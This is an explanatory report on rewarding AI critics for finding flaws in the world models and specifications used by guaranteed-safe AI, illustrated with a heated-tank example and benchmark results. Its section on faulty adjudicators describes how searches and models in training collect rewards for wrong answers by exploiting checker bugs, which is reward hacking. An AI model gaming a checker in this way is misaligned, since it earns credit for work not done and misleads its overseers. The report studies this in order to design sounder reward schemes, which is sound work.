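# Rewarding AI critics for flaws found in world models and specifications

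## World models, specifications and the critic's job

Some proposals for safe AI rely on a mathematical proof instead of passed tests. They require a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification, which states mathematically which outcomes are acceptable. A procedure called the verifier then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or bounds the chance that it doesn't. The proof is only as good as the world model and specification, and AI systems can now write both. One remedy is to reward other AI systems, called critics, for finding flaws in the world model or specification. Whether this works depends on the details of the reward and on what flaws there are to find.

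### The guaranteed-safe design

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named this family of proposals in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that testers can search hard, find nothing, and still miss a serious failure. They point out that ChatGPT was evaluated for months, yet users got around its precautions within a day of its release. They therefore want a statement that covers every case, including those nobody thought to test.

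A heated tank that holds 100 litres illustrates how the parts work together. In the world model, water flows in at 0 to 10 litres a minute, and the outlet drains 12 litres a minute when open. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100 litres. The AI system is a controller that reads the level once a minute and keeps the outlet open whenever it reads 80 litres or more. The tank starts half full. If a reading is just under 80, the outlet stays shut for a minute, so the next reading is below 90. If that reading is 80 or more, the outlet opens and drains at least 2 litres a minute more than the inlet adds. The level therefore never reaches 90 litres, which is well within the specification.

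The formal version in the paper has the same parts. A policy π (here the controller) chooses actions based on its past observations and actions. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because some uncertainty comes without probabilities. The tank model, for example, gives only a range of possible inflows, so the proof has to hold across the whole range. A specification ψ takes the policy and the model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in some permissible set.

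The real tank does not appear in ψ(π, m). The proof is still valuable because it holds regardless of how the controller was produced or how hard its internals are to interpret. But it leaves open whether inflow really stays under 10 litres, and whether "never exceeds 100" is all the owner wanted. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and give a simple formula for how errors in the model weaken the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, then a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one-minute steps and an ε of one in ten thousand, a property proved for a day holds for the real tank with a probability of at least about 87 percent. Somebody has to supply ε separately, because it does not come from the proof.

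The proposal also includes monitors that watch the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a backup controller that takes over when they appear. This helps with a wrong model once its errors start to show, but it does little for a wrong specification, because a tank can behave exactly as the model predicts while doing something its owner would hate.

### Why trust moves to the two texts

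Engineers can write the world model for an aircraft controller by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that they can do this for systems that deal with human users, the economy or an ecosystem, and one of their proposals is to have large language models write the world model as a program that describes the random processes involved. They grade ways of making a world model from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. An AI-written model gets a 2, a 3 or possibly a 4, depending largely on how thoroughly somebody audits it. Their scale for specifications runs to 7 and has a similar entry at 5, which also depends heavily on auditing, since AI writes the parts and people audit every one.

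The proof needs much less trust, even if an AI system found it. Checking a proof is mechanical, and according to the paper, a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. Finding proofs is also getting easier. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. The benchmark gave off-the-shelf language models only the specification for each task, so it did not test whether they could write one. The models produced code with a valid proof for 82 percent of the tasks in the language Dafny, 44 percent in Verus/Rust and 27 percent in Lean.

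No small checker can do the same for the world model and the specification, because the model has to match the world and the specification has to match what somebody wants. Nora Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of ARIA's programme of that name, that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions".

Hillel Wayne, a consultant on formal methods, shows how this goes wrong in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (2026). He takes apart a project whose specifications came from a language model. One of them defines when a program may import a snapshot of data: either the policy allows unsigned imports or the snapshot carries a signature. Two checks follow. Under a policy that forbids unsigned imports, an unsigned snapshot must stay out; and a signed snapshot may come in. Both are true by the definition alone, whatever the software does. This is a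 vacuous specification, one that every system satisfies, so that a proof of it says nothing. (The file did not even compile, so nobody had run it.)

Wayne reports finding vacuous properties in almost every AI-written specification he meets. He bases this on a couple of worked cases and his impression as a practitioner in March 2026, which he says may be out of date within months. He also includes a far richer property that an expert got from a language model, so inexperienced users may be partly to blame. Even so, a successful proof doesn't reveal this fault, because vacuous specifications are the easiest to prove.

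### Four flaws in the tank

The tank's two texts are a few lines long and still have room for four different flaws.

The false bound is in the world model. Suppose a plant log shows an inflow of 14 litres a minute. With the outlet open, the level rises by 2 litres a minute, and a tank at 80 litres reaches the brim in ten minutes even though the controller does exactly what the proof assumed. The log entry is a counterexample, a concrete case that shows the world model is false. A counterexample to a specification is a case where the specification permits or forbids the wrong thing.

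The missing lower limit is a flaw in the specification. The verifier passes a controller that leaves the outlet open permanently, because the level never exceeds 100. With no water coming in, a full tank then runs dry in under nine minutes and the heater burns out. The world model may be perfect here, but the specification leaves out something the owner wanted.

The contradictory assumption can go unnoticed anywhere in a long model. Suppose the model limits inflow to at most 10 litres a minute, but the author, describing the pump that feeds the tank, adds that inflow is always at least 12. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so the verifier can now prove that the level never exceeds 100, or even 1, under any controller, including one that never opens the outlet. This makes the specification vacuous, although its wording hasn't changed.

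The model also omits the valve fault, since it has no variable for a blocked outlet. If the outlet blocks when the tank holds 80 litres and inflow is 10 litres a minute, the tank is full in two minutes. No blockage has been recorded yet, so a critic that raises this flaw has to rely on argument rather than a log. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover all potential effects that bear on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. The model's author could comply by letting the open outlet drain anything from 0 to 12 litres a minute. The proof then fails, and the owner has to fit a second outlet or knowingly accept the gap, either of which seems better than not noticing it.

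### What the critic does

Here, the author is the AI system that writes the world model or specification. A critic reads the text and reports a flaw. An adjudicator, which may be a program, an experiment or a person, decides whether the flaw is real. A confirmed flaw is one that the adjudicator accepts. A false alarm is a reported flaw that is not real. The designer sets the rewards.

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critic's report as a claim together with a witness, meaning enough evidence for a checker to evaluate the claim within a fixed budget. Its critics attack questions and answers, but the definition also applies easily to world models. The log entry of 14 litres is a witness. The claim about the blocked outlet so far has no evidence that a program could run, which is why the choice of adjudicator matters so much. Under the paper's rules, a critic can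 also object that an answer skips too many steps to check within the budget. The same objection would suit a world model of many thousand lines.

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss critics in one sentence of the paper that named the guaranteed-safe design. They suggest that AI systems could "critique proposed specifications" or generate "examples of cases where two candidate specifications differ". For the tank, two candidates might be "never exceeds 100" and "stays between 20 and 100". Both allow 60 litres, but only the first allows 5, and an owner who looks at the 5-litre case with the heater running will know which to keep. The sentence doesn't explain why a critic would look for the revealing case when an easier one is available.

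### Where the work stands

ARIA funds the design through the Safeguarded AI programme, which is backed by £59m according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. In its first thesis, of early 2024, ARIA aimed to show frontier AI working in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped for agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". ARIA changed this plan in November 2025. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected. He thought many of the machine-learning capabilities that ARIA had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway. ARIA stopped the competition to fund them and moved its £18m to the toolkit for writing and checking formal texts.

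Ammann, who has since taken over as director, says in the second thesis that this toolkit lets "fleets of AI agents" produce formally verified artifacts, such as code that carries a proof. Her plan includes critics, though she doesn't call them that. For auditing, she wants tools that find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that people can build justified confidence in a specification. In an earlier call, ARIA also imagined AI assistants that would help people write and review world models and specifications. In both documents the findings go to a human reviewer, and Ammann proposes no reward for producing them. At one point in her thesis, counterexamples do go back to AI agents, but these are counterexamples to proof certificates, and the model and specification don't change.

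ARIA's cybersecurity call comes closest to funding a paid critic. Verification removes bugs only relative to a specification, which ARIA acknowledges may itself be incomplete, so the call seeks one independent red team, a group that attacks systems to expose their weaknesses, with AI as part of its method. The builders work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify, one for the attack and one to review the results. The red team may watch the building throughout. ARIA pays the team's budget of £2–3m at milestones tied to the cycles, for deliverables that meet its acceptance criteria. This is closer to a salary than a bounty, because it secures a week of effort per cycle but lets the team decide whether to spend it on subtle flaws or easy ones.

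### Two meanings of reward

In machine learning, a reward is usually a number that scores a system's behaviour during training. An algorithm uses it to adjust the system's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. *RLAC* (2025) uses rewards this way to train a language model that writes free-form text. A critic names one criterion that the text probably violates, an external validator checks whether it does, and the result is used to update both the writer and the critic. The idea is that a text meets all of its criteria exactly when it meets the one it is most likely to fail, so if the critic reliably finds that one, the validator doesn't need to check the rest.

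A reward can also be a payment to a finished system whose weights no longer change, such as money for the company that operates the critic or a larger computing budget for the next search. This works only if the operator or the critic responds to it. The operator may buy more computation when flaws pay better, or the critic may take account of an offer in its instructions. A training signal needs no such response, but it reinforces whatever the adjudicator accepts. If the adjudicator tends to accept vague claims that sound impressive, the critic will learn to make them.

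The difference matters when designers borrow from bug bounties, in which companies pay outside researchers to report security faults. A human bounty hunter weighs the pay against the hours and can go elsewhere. An operator who pays for a finished critic's computation makes much the same calculation, so lessons about price should carry over reasonably well. They carry over poorly to a critic in training, because the designer decides how many searches it makes and it cannot quit. A thousand hunters also have different educations and habits and tend to look in different places, while a thousand copies of one model may all check the inflow log and overlook the valve. Lessons about sorting real reports from false ones probably apply under either meaning.

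### How direct the evidence is

Nobody appears to have published a trial in which AI critics earn rewards for finding flaws in a full safety world model. *RLAC* uses a similar method, but its critics judge ordinary text. The closest work in subject may be *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), which deals with AI-written marking schemes for medical tasks. Such a scheme is an informal specification with a familiar weakness. A criterion that only checks whether an answer "mentions that" something is the case will reward a keyword even in a useless answer. An adversary model exploits such criteria and then patches them. It keeps finding new loopholes in later rounds, which is encouraging for the use of critics but suggests that the patched marking schemes still have flaws.

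The remaining evidence comes from computer code, machine-checked proofs, bug bounties and economic theory. Code and proofs probably make the critic's job look easier than it is, because a failing test or a rejected proof settles many disputes within seconds. The false bound and the contradictory assumption are roughly that kind of flaw, since a log or a solver can expose them. Recognizing the missing lower limit as a flaw requires someone who knows what the owner wanted, and recognizing the blocked valve requires someone willing to take an argument seriously before anything has gone wrong.

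## Deciding what counts as a flaw and who confirms it

A scheme can reward critics only for flaws that its adjudicator can confirm. If the adjudicator is a program that looks for contradictions, critics will look for contradictions, and reporting the tank's blocked outlet will earn them nothing. The designer therefore has to decide what evidence counts, and who judges it, before setting any rewards. Each of the four flaws in the tank needs a different kind of confirmation. A solver can expose the contradictory assumption in seconds, while a technician may need weeks to confirm the valve fault.

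### From a solver to a spare valve

A solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas. To confirm the contradictory assumption, the designer gives the solver everything the model assumes about inflow and asks for a value that satisfies all of it. No number is both at most 10 and at least 12, so the solver reports that none exists. To check for vacuity, the designer runs the verifier on a controller that never opens the outlet. This controller should fail, because at full inflow a half-full tank starts to overflow after five minutes. If it passes, the model or the specification has a flaw.

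Such faults are common enough to make the check worthwhile. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 verifier-accepted specifications of short Java methods. Most came from six language models and the rest from two older tools. Of these specifications, 22.7 percent had no postcondition, which is the part that states what the output must be. In 1,888 cases the model had returned the program without any specification. One of the older tools, Houdini, proposes conditions from templates and deletes those that the verifier refutes. The verifier never refutes a condition on the inputs, so Houdini keeps them all, including ones that contradict each other. Houdini had the highest acceptance rate of all the approaches, yet 90.7 percent of its accepted specifications with a postcondition excluded every valid input.

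A prover sometimes fails to find a proof, and an adjudicator shouldn't treat that failure as a verdict. For each case, Misu and colleagues try to prove that the specification accepts it and, separately, that the specification rejects it. If neither proof succeeds within five minutes, they leave the case undecided. Where a specification relies on auxiliary conditions, they also discard any case in which both proofs succeed, since anything can be proved from contradictory conditions. For a critic, such a pair of proofs would be a useful finding because it directly exposes the contradiction.

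Confirming that the bound is false requires recorded data. Comparing the logged inflow of 14 with the bound of 10 is trivial. Most of the work is deciding whether to believe the entry, because the flow meter may have stuck or somebody may have logged the wrong unit. The level readings can settle this, since with the outlet open, an inflow of 14 raises the level by 2 litres a minute, whereas an inflow of 10 or less lowers it by at least 2. One credible entry is enough to refute a hard limit, but not a claim about probability.

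Logs only cover what happened under the controller running at the time. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of world models learned from data, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A new controller may therefore steer into conditions that the log doesn't cover. They conclude that predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety. Likewise, the tank's model could match five years of records and still be wrong about a blocked outlet.

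A person who knows what the owner wants, most simply the owner, has to decide whether the missing lower limit is a flaw. The critic presents a case, such as 5 litres in the tank with the heater on, and shows that the specification permits it. The owner then says whether that is acceptable, which is much easier than judging whether the specification is right. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026), a post on the blog Proofs and Intuitions, Yueyang Feng and Ilya Sergey call an expert reader the most reliable check on a specification, but add that reading formal specifications fluently takes considerable training.

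People also seem to agree more about cases. Misu and colleagues had two experienced doctoral students rate 100 whole specifications and 64 single checks. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the students' agreement was 0.75 on whether a specification was adequate and 0.94 on the single checks. They were judging specifications of finished programs, so the intended behaviour was fairly clear. An owner's wishes may be less clear, and two owners may disagree about how much water to waste, so the scheme should name one person whose answer counts.

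Confirming the missing valve fault may require a new experiment. A technician could run the plant's unfiltered water through a spare valve and open and close it a thousand times. A blockage would show that the critic was right, but the absence of one would be much less conclusive. At the usual 95 percent confidence, a thousand openings without a blockage are still compatible with a rate of about 3 blockages per 1,000 openings, or one every 17 days or so if the outlet opens twenty times a day. The technician should therefore write down in advance which result would confirm the claim, and the report shouldn't be counted as a false alarm just because the valve didn't block.

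Someone other than the critic has to decide which experiments are worth running, because the critic bears none of the cost. The critic can sometimes make an experiment unnecessary, for example by finding the manufacturer's failure records for the same valve, where the adjudicator can look up the answer.

### Running a specification on right and wrong outputs

A tester can check a specification much like a program, by giving it a concrete case whose correct verdict is already known and seeing whether it returns that verdict. For the tank, a case is a minute-by-minute record of the level and of whether the heater was on. The specification "never exceeds 100" wrongly accepts a record showing 5 litres with the heater on. The stricter "stays between 20 and 100" correctly rejects that record, but it also wrongly rejects one from cleaning day, when the tank is empty and the heater is off.

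A specification that accepts wrong outputs is more dangerous than one that rejects right outputs, because the verifier may certify a bad controller without any sign of trouble. When a specification rejects right outputs, good controllers fail to verify, and somebody will probably ask why. For assumptions, the more dangerous error is wrongly excluding real conditions, which makes the proof easier but silently reduces what it covers. The tank's false bound does this by excluding an inflow of 14.

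Researchers name these errors inconsistently, which matters to anyone who copies a definition into a reward rule. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) calls a specification "sound" if it accepts no wrong outputs. Misu and colleagues call roughly the same property "completeness". *SpecRL* (2026) also uses "completeness", but it judges outputs by what the program actually does, whether or not anyone intended that behavior. A rule is safer if it says "accepts a wrong output" or "rejects a right output" and states who decides which outputs are right.

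*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, for its tests. A language model reads each problem in English and writes a specification for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. One part of the specification defines which inputs are valid, and another defines which outputs are correct.

In one of their examples, the task is to find the leftmost position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the number 20 first occurs at position 1, counting from 0. A specification that only requires the chosen position to hold a 20 also accepts position 3, which is wrong. Another specification requires each number to be larger than the one before, so it excludes this valid list.

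Right cases come from the official tests that the site publishes, and wrong ones come from its "hacks", which are inputs that one competitor submits to break another's program after it has passed those tests. If the program answers wrongly, Agarwal and colleagues keep the input and the answer as a pair that a good specification must reject. If the site rejects the input as invalid, they keep it to test whether the specification rejects it too. An average problem has 55 wrong outputs and 21 invalid inputs, alongside about 80 right cases of each kind. Because people made the hacks to beat real programs, they tend to hit corner cases that an author overlooks.

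A specification passes only if it gets every case right. With a budget of $2.50 per problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 77.8 percent of problems, GPT-5.3-Codex on 57.8 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 on 51.1 percent. Three open-weight models scored between 21 and 26 percent, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. If Agarwal and colleagues had tested only the cases a specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 76.6 percent. Roughly a quarter of its specifications that would pass on those cases alone also accept a case they should reject.

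Lack of programming skill doesn't explain most of this. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification and for which they could also test its ordinary code. Its code solved 153 of them.

Wrong outputs test a specification much better when they are hard to reject. Almost any specification for the tank rejects a level of 500 litres, so that test reveals little. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a strong language model study a specification and write a program that satisfies it while computing the wrong thing. It then runs the program and keeps only the outputs that the specification accepts but that differ from those of a trusted reference program.

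They used this to strengthen VERINA, a benchmark of programming tasks in the proof language Lean. They raised the number of wrong outputs per task from about 13 to 1,114 and added many more correct cases and invalid inputs. The computation cost less than $59. GPT-5.5's score for writing specifications fell from 68.78 to 44.44 percent. The models whose specifications they had attacked were all older than GPT-5.5, so loopholes found in one model's specifications evidently recur in another's.

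Bai and colleagues' program writer already does much of what a critic should do, and each output they keep is a counterexample to a specification. But the method relies on the reference program for the right answer, and it suits tasks where each input has only one right output. The tank's owner has no reference program, so although a critic can produce the 5-litre case just as easily, somebody still has to confirm that it is wrong.

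Trusted references can also be faulty. Feng and Sergey applied property-based testing, in which a program generates many inputs and checks whether a stated property holds for each. They found that about 10 percent of the specifications in leading benchmarks for verified code were too weak. According to Sergey's announcement of the post, these were published, human-written specifications. They recommend the method as a lightweight alternative to having a prover work through selected inputs. A critic who disagrees with the reference answer may therefore well be right, so a reward scheme should include some way to appeal.

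Tests of this kind can misjudge a specification. Misu and colleagues score specifications on both right and wrong outputs, and only 35.6 percent of the accepted specifications passed at least three quarters of the decided checks on each type of output. This pass mark matched the students' agreed judgement on 67 of 100 specifications. Most of the mismatches came from specifications that excluded valid inputs, which a score based only on outputs can overlook. A scheme that tested only outputs would therefore give critics little reason to report an assumption like the tank's false bound.

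### Language models as judges

Letting a language model decide whether a specification is flawed would save human time, but the model may miss flaws. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 191 specifications that it had written itself, each of which compiled but failed at least one executable test. The model passed 49 of them, or 25.7 percent. It was judging its own output, so a different judge might do better. The test also did not measure how often the model would reject a good specification.

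Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Code-Augur* that a language model checking another's judgement tends to overlook the same corner cases, which may explain the misses. If the author never thought of a blocked outlet, a judge with the same training may find the critic's report of one far-fetched. A model is probably more useful for routine work, such as sorting reports by the kind of evidence they need, as long as it can't reject a report on its own.

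### When a program and its specification disagree

Often nobody knows in advance which output is right, and the only finding is that a program and its specification disagree. Luo and colleagues built Code-Augur around such disagreements. In it, a language-model agent searches a program for security holes. Whenever the agent judges a piece of code to be safe, it writes the assumption behind that judgement into the program as an assertion, a condition that the program checks as it runs. A fuzzer, which runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs, then looks for one that violates the assertion.

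Their worked example is a fault in Little CMS, a library that converts colours. Two parts of the library need to agree on how many channels a pixel has. An earlier check seems to guarantee this, but it has an exception for one special format, so a crafted colour profile can make one part count 13 channels and the other only 1. The fault has no visible effect until the program later tries to read 13 channels from a four-byte buffer and runs past the end. An assertion that the two counts are equal fails much earlier, where the mistake occurs.

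In that example the assertion was right and the program was wrong. The program can also be correct and the assertion too strict, in which case the agent weakens the assertion and the search continues. The violation looks the same in both cases. Code-Augur has a language model decide which case applies by reproducing the violation and inspecting the program's state.

If the model finds the program at fault, a further stage requires an input that an attacker could really send and checks that the fault is within the audit's declared scope. There seems to be no similar check when the model finds the assertion at fault, so the process could miss a real bug. Even so, Luo and colleagues found 22 new vulnerabilities in widely used open-source projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them.

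When a system has a proof, there are fewer possible explanations for an apparent failure. Suppose the level sensor on a tank with a verified controller reads 101 litres, which the proof rules out within the world model. Then either the model is wrong, the sensor is wrong, or the plant isn't running the controller that the verifier checked. If instead the specification requires at least 20 litres and an alarm goes off because the owner has drained the tank to clean it, the specification is at fault.

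A critic that reports either event is useful even if it blames the wrong text. It makes sense to reward the critic for reporting a disagreement that turns out to matter and let the adjudicator work out which text to repair. If only one kind of blame were rewarded, critics would soon learn to assign that kind.

### Adjudicators that pay for the wrong thing

An automated adjudicator is software and has bugs of its own. Suppose a script confirms reports against the tank's inflow bound by looking for a number above 10 in the quoted log line. A line that begins "14:05" and records an inflow of 9.2 will then count as a flaw, as will nearly every line logged between 11 a.m. and midnight. A critic in training can benefit from this without understanding the script, once it has quoted an afternoon entry and received the reward.

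Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, tested how quickly a search finds such mistakes. Ray wrote deliberately faulty checkers for mathematical answers, structured commands to software tools, and short programs, and generated wrong answers for each. The faulty checkers accepted 83, 87 and 56 percent of the wrong answers respectively, while stricter versions accepted none of them. The faulty mathematics checker took the first number it found anywhere in the text, which is much the same bug as the one in the tank script.

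A simple search that saw only the reward and chose from a fixed pool of answer templates found a wrong answer that earned a reward within two attempts in 94 of 100 trials. Another search, which kept and varied whatever scored well, ended with an average reward of 0.97 on the mathematics tasks, although the strict checker approved only 15 percent of its answers. Ray put the bugs in on purpose, so these figures show how damaging a bug can be but are little evidence of how common such bugs are.

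Existing checkers gave a milder result. The open-source tool math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. In all 10, the right number appeared in the prose but wasn't marked as the final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60 wrong answers and all 40 right ones, but it could read only 76 of the 100 texts, compared with 90 for math-verify. A third tool rejected all 80 of the faulty commands that Ray gave it, but it couldn't read any of them. An adjudicator should therefore count unreadable reports separately from rejected ones, especially if rejection carries a penalty.

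Ray's searches were small programs, whereas Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied language models during training. Three small models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters learned to write short Python programs. In one version of the training, the reward came from the benchmark's original tests, about three per task, and in the other it came from roughly a hundred additional tests per task.

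For one of the models, Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and found that 47.57 percent were verifiably wrong. Some of the other failures were artifacts of the tests themselves, so failing the larger test suite didn't always mean a program was wrong.

Zhang found no evidence that the models learned to exploit the weak tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs was about as high in the first steps of training as at the end, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Training seems to have rewarded mistakes that the models were already making. On new tasks, the model trained on the better tests scored only 0.2 percentage points higher than the one trained on the weak tests. But training lasted just 400 steps, and Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer runs.

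The two studies are compatible. Ray's search could easily find wrong answers that earned rewards, and it soon concentrated on them. Zhang's models produced honest-looking attempts, some of which were wrong but accepted. The designer loses money in either case. How a strong critic would behave over a long period is unknown, so a cautious designer should expect it to find the adjudicator's bugs. Zhang also points out that errors from a weak test are worse than random ones, because random errors tend to average out over training, while a weak test keeps rewarding the same wrong program.

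A check before training can show where false rewards will occur. Zhang had the untrained model attempt each task 16 times and counted the programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. This count predicted well which tasks would later produce false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80. For the tank, the designer could ask a critic for a few hundred reports before offering any reward, run the script on them, and have a technician look at a sample of the reports it confirmed. This check would reveal the afternoon log entries almost immediately.

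Wrongly rejected reports are harder to spot. If the owner keeps dismissing reports about the heater because they are tedious to read, critics will stop sending them. The records will then show few complaints about the heater, and the specification will look better than it is. Having a second person review some of the rejected reports partly fixes this.

### A written rule for the tank

With these precautions, a rule for the tank might read as follows.

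1. A report quotes the faulty line of the world model or specification, or names what the text leaves out.
2. It describes one concrete case and attaches the evidence that the case requires.
   - For a contradiction, it lists the conflicting lines. For a vacuous specification, it supplies a controller that never opens the outlet and the verifier's proof that this controller passes. A solver or proof checker decides.
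   - For a false number, it gives the log entry with its time, instrument and unit, together with the level readings for the same minutes. A script decides, and a technician steps in if the readings don't fit the entry.
   - For a specification that permits or forbids the wrong thing, it gives a minute-by-minute record of the level, inflow, outlet and heater. A program confirms how the specification treats the record, and the owner says whether the outcome is acceptable.
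   - For a missing effect, it proposes an experiment of at most a week on a spare part and states which result would confirm the effect. The owner may refuse the experiment.
3. If the flaw is a false number or a missing effect, the verifier repeats the proof with the correction in place. The report counts only if the proof now fails.
4. The adjudicator answers "confirmed", "rejected" or "undecided". A report that the software can't read, or an experiment without a clear result, is undecided.

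The third clause keeps critics from being paid for trivial flaws, but it also denies payment for some errors that could matter later. Suppose the log shows an inflow of 11 litres a minute. The bound of 10 is false, but this controller still keeps the level below 91 litres because the open outlet drains 12 litres a minute. The proof therefore still holds, and the report earns nothing. If the owner later installs a smaller outlet that drains only 10.5 litres a minute, relying on the same false bound could flood the room.

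The rule would also almost never reward a critic for finding a rare fault. Suppose the outlet blocks once in 10,000 openings, which at twenty openings a day is about once every 500 days, often enough to worry any owner. A week's experiment with 1,000 openings has less than a 10 percent chance of showing the fault. Tests on a spare part will hardly ever reveal two faults that are dangerous only in combination. The rule can't reward a critic for finding a wrong probability either, since no single log entry can refute one.

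The owner's judgement also limits which flaws critics are rewarded for finding. If the outlet empties hot water into a stream and the owner doesn't mind, a report about dead fish describes an outcome the adjudicator considers acceptable. A critic could prove every step of its case and still not be rewarded. Under this rule critics have no reason to look for any of these flaws, so it would be better for the owner to pay an engineer a fixed salary to look for them.

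## Setting the payment for a confirmed flaw

A critic has to search without any guarantee of finding a flaw, so the payment for a confirmed flaw must cover the unsuccessful searches as well as the successful one. If it doesn't, an operator who pays for the critic's computation will sensibly choose not to look for such flaws.

### When a search is worth its cost

Let μ be the chance that a flaw exists, q the chance that one search finds it if it does, c the cost of the search, and v the payment for a confirmed flaw. A search earns v with probability μq, so its average income is μqv. It is worth making only if

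μqv > c, which is the same as v > c/(μq).

With invented numbers for the tank, the required payment differs fiftyfold between two equally likely flaws. Suppose the inflow bound is false with probability 0.2. Searching the plant log costs 1 and exposes a false bound half the time, so the payment must exceed 1/(0.2 × 0.5) = 10. The missing valve fault is just as likely to exist, but the critic has to think of something the model leaves out and then gather evidence for it. If this costs 5 and succeeds one time in twenty when the fault exists, the payment must exceed 5/(0.2 × 0.05) = 500.

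At a flat price of 50, the log search earns a critic 5 on average and costs 1, while the valve search earns 0.5 and costs 5, so only the log search is worth running. A flat price above 500 makes both worthwhile, but the owner then pays more than 500 for a log entry that a critic would have looked up for little more than 10.

The owner should pay at most W, the value to them of learning about the flaw. If knowing about the valve is worth only 300 to the owner, no payment makes sense for both sides, and the search shouldn't happen.

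These are averages, and a small operator may run out of money before earning them. An operator who runs the valve search on 100 different plants spends 500 and still has a 37 percent chance of earning nothing, so the payment probably has to be well above the minimum.

### Rivals for one prize

Now suppose four critics search the log independently and the designer awards the prize to one of the successful critics at random. If the bound is false, at least one critic finds the flaw with probability 1 − (1 − q)⁴, or about 0.94. Each critic is equally likely to get the prize, so each wins with probability μ(1 − (1 − q)⁴)/4, or about 0.047, and the payment must exceed about 21.

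| Flaw | μ | q | c | Minimum payment, one critic | Minimum payment, four critics and one prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False bound | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 21 |
| Missing valve fault | 0.2 | 0.05 | 5 | 500 | 539 |

Competition between critics doubles the payment needed for the flaw that is easy to find but hardly changes the payment for the hard one, because two critics seldom find the hard one at the same time.

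*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) analyses the general case. In its model the object of the search certainly exists, which is why the tank calculation has an extra μ. Each searcher knows its own cost but not the others'. In equilibrium, a searcher takes part only if its cost is below a cut-off, which equals the prize times the chance of winning it. That chance is the probability that someone finds the object, divided by the expected number of searchers.

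Inviting more people lowers the cut-off cost below which each one chooses to search, and sometimes this reduces the overall chance of a find. In one example, nearly everyone has a cost close to the prize, and anyone who searches succeeds. The chance that somebody finds the object is 31.1 percent with two people invited and 29.2 percent with four. The loss is small, and under a mild condition on costs it disappears when the object is hard enough to find. A designer therefore has more reason to limit the number of searchers for log searches than for valve faults, which are harder to find.

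Even an unlimited crowd can fail to find a flaw. Gersbach and colleagues analyze a case with a prize of 1, a q of one half, and search costs spread evenly between 0.25 and 1.25. However many people are invited, only about three search, and the chance of success never exceeds 80 percent. It approaches certainty only if some people can search at almost no cost. Every AI search uses some computation, so AI critics also have a minimum search cost.

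They also derive the best prize for a very large crowd. With μ added, it is

v = W c ln(μqW/c) / (μqW − c),

where c is now the lowest search cost in the crowd. If learning of either flaw is worth 1,000 to the owner, the best prize is about 47 for the false bound and 693 for the valve fault. At those prizes, the crowd finds a false bound 99 percent of the time but an existing valve fault only 50 percent of the time. Beyond that point, further valve searches would cost the owner more than they bring in. So even an owner who knows every number in the formula should accept an even chance of missing the fault.

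The model also applies to the salaried engineer who looks for flaws the written rule can't reward. An expert who searches regardless of cost and competes for the same prize discourages other searchers. If the expert isn't very good, the overall chance of finding a flaw can fall. Giving the engineer a separate list of flaws to look for would be safer.

### First finder, shared prize or payment per report

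Dividing the prize equally among all finders gives each critic the same average income as drawing one of them by lot, so the minimum of 21 applies to both. The designer could instead pay every critic who reports the flaw. Each critic's income then doesn't depend on its rivals, so a payment of 10 is enough. At the minimum payments, the owner pays four critics a total of 4 on average under either rule, which equals the cost of their four searches. However, critics can abuse the two rules in different ways.

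Paying for each report encourages duplicates. Once one critic has found the log entry, reporting it again takes almost no effort and earns just as much. An operator can therefore report it through several critics, and friendly operators can share it with each other.

Paying only the first finder removes the reward for duplicate reports, but it also favors speed. A slow critic that looks in unusual places earns nothing from the easy flaws, because faster critics report them first, and its operator may withdraw it before it finds a hard one. Critics also have an incentive to file incomplete reports to claim priority, unless the designer dates each report from when its evidence is complete.

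Critics may also hoard flaws if they expect a higher payment later. Google used to run Pwnium, a hacking contest, on one day a year. Willis (2015) explains in *Pwnium V* that anyone who found a serious enough chain of bugs between contests would very likely save it for the next one. Google's users stayed exposed in the meantime, and the finder risked someone else reporting the same bugs. Google therefore began accepting these reports all year, with a top reward of $50,000.

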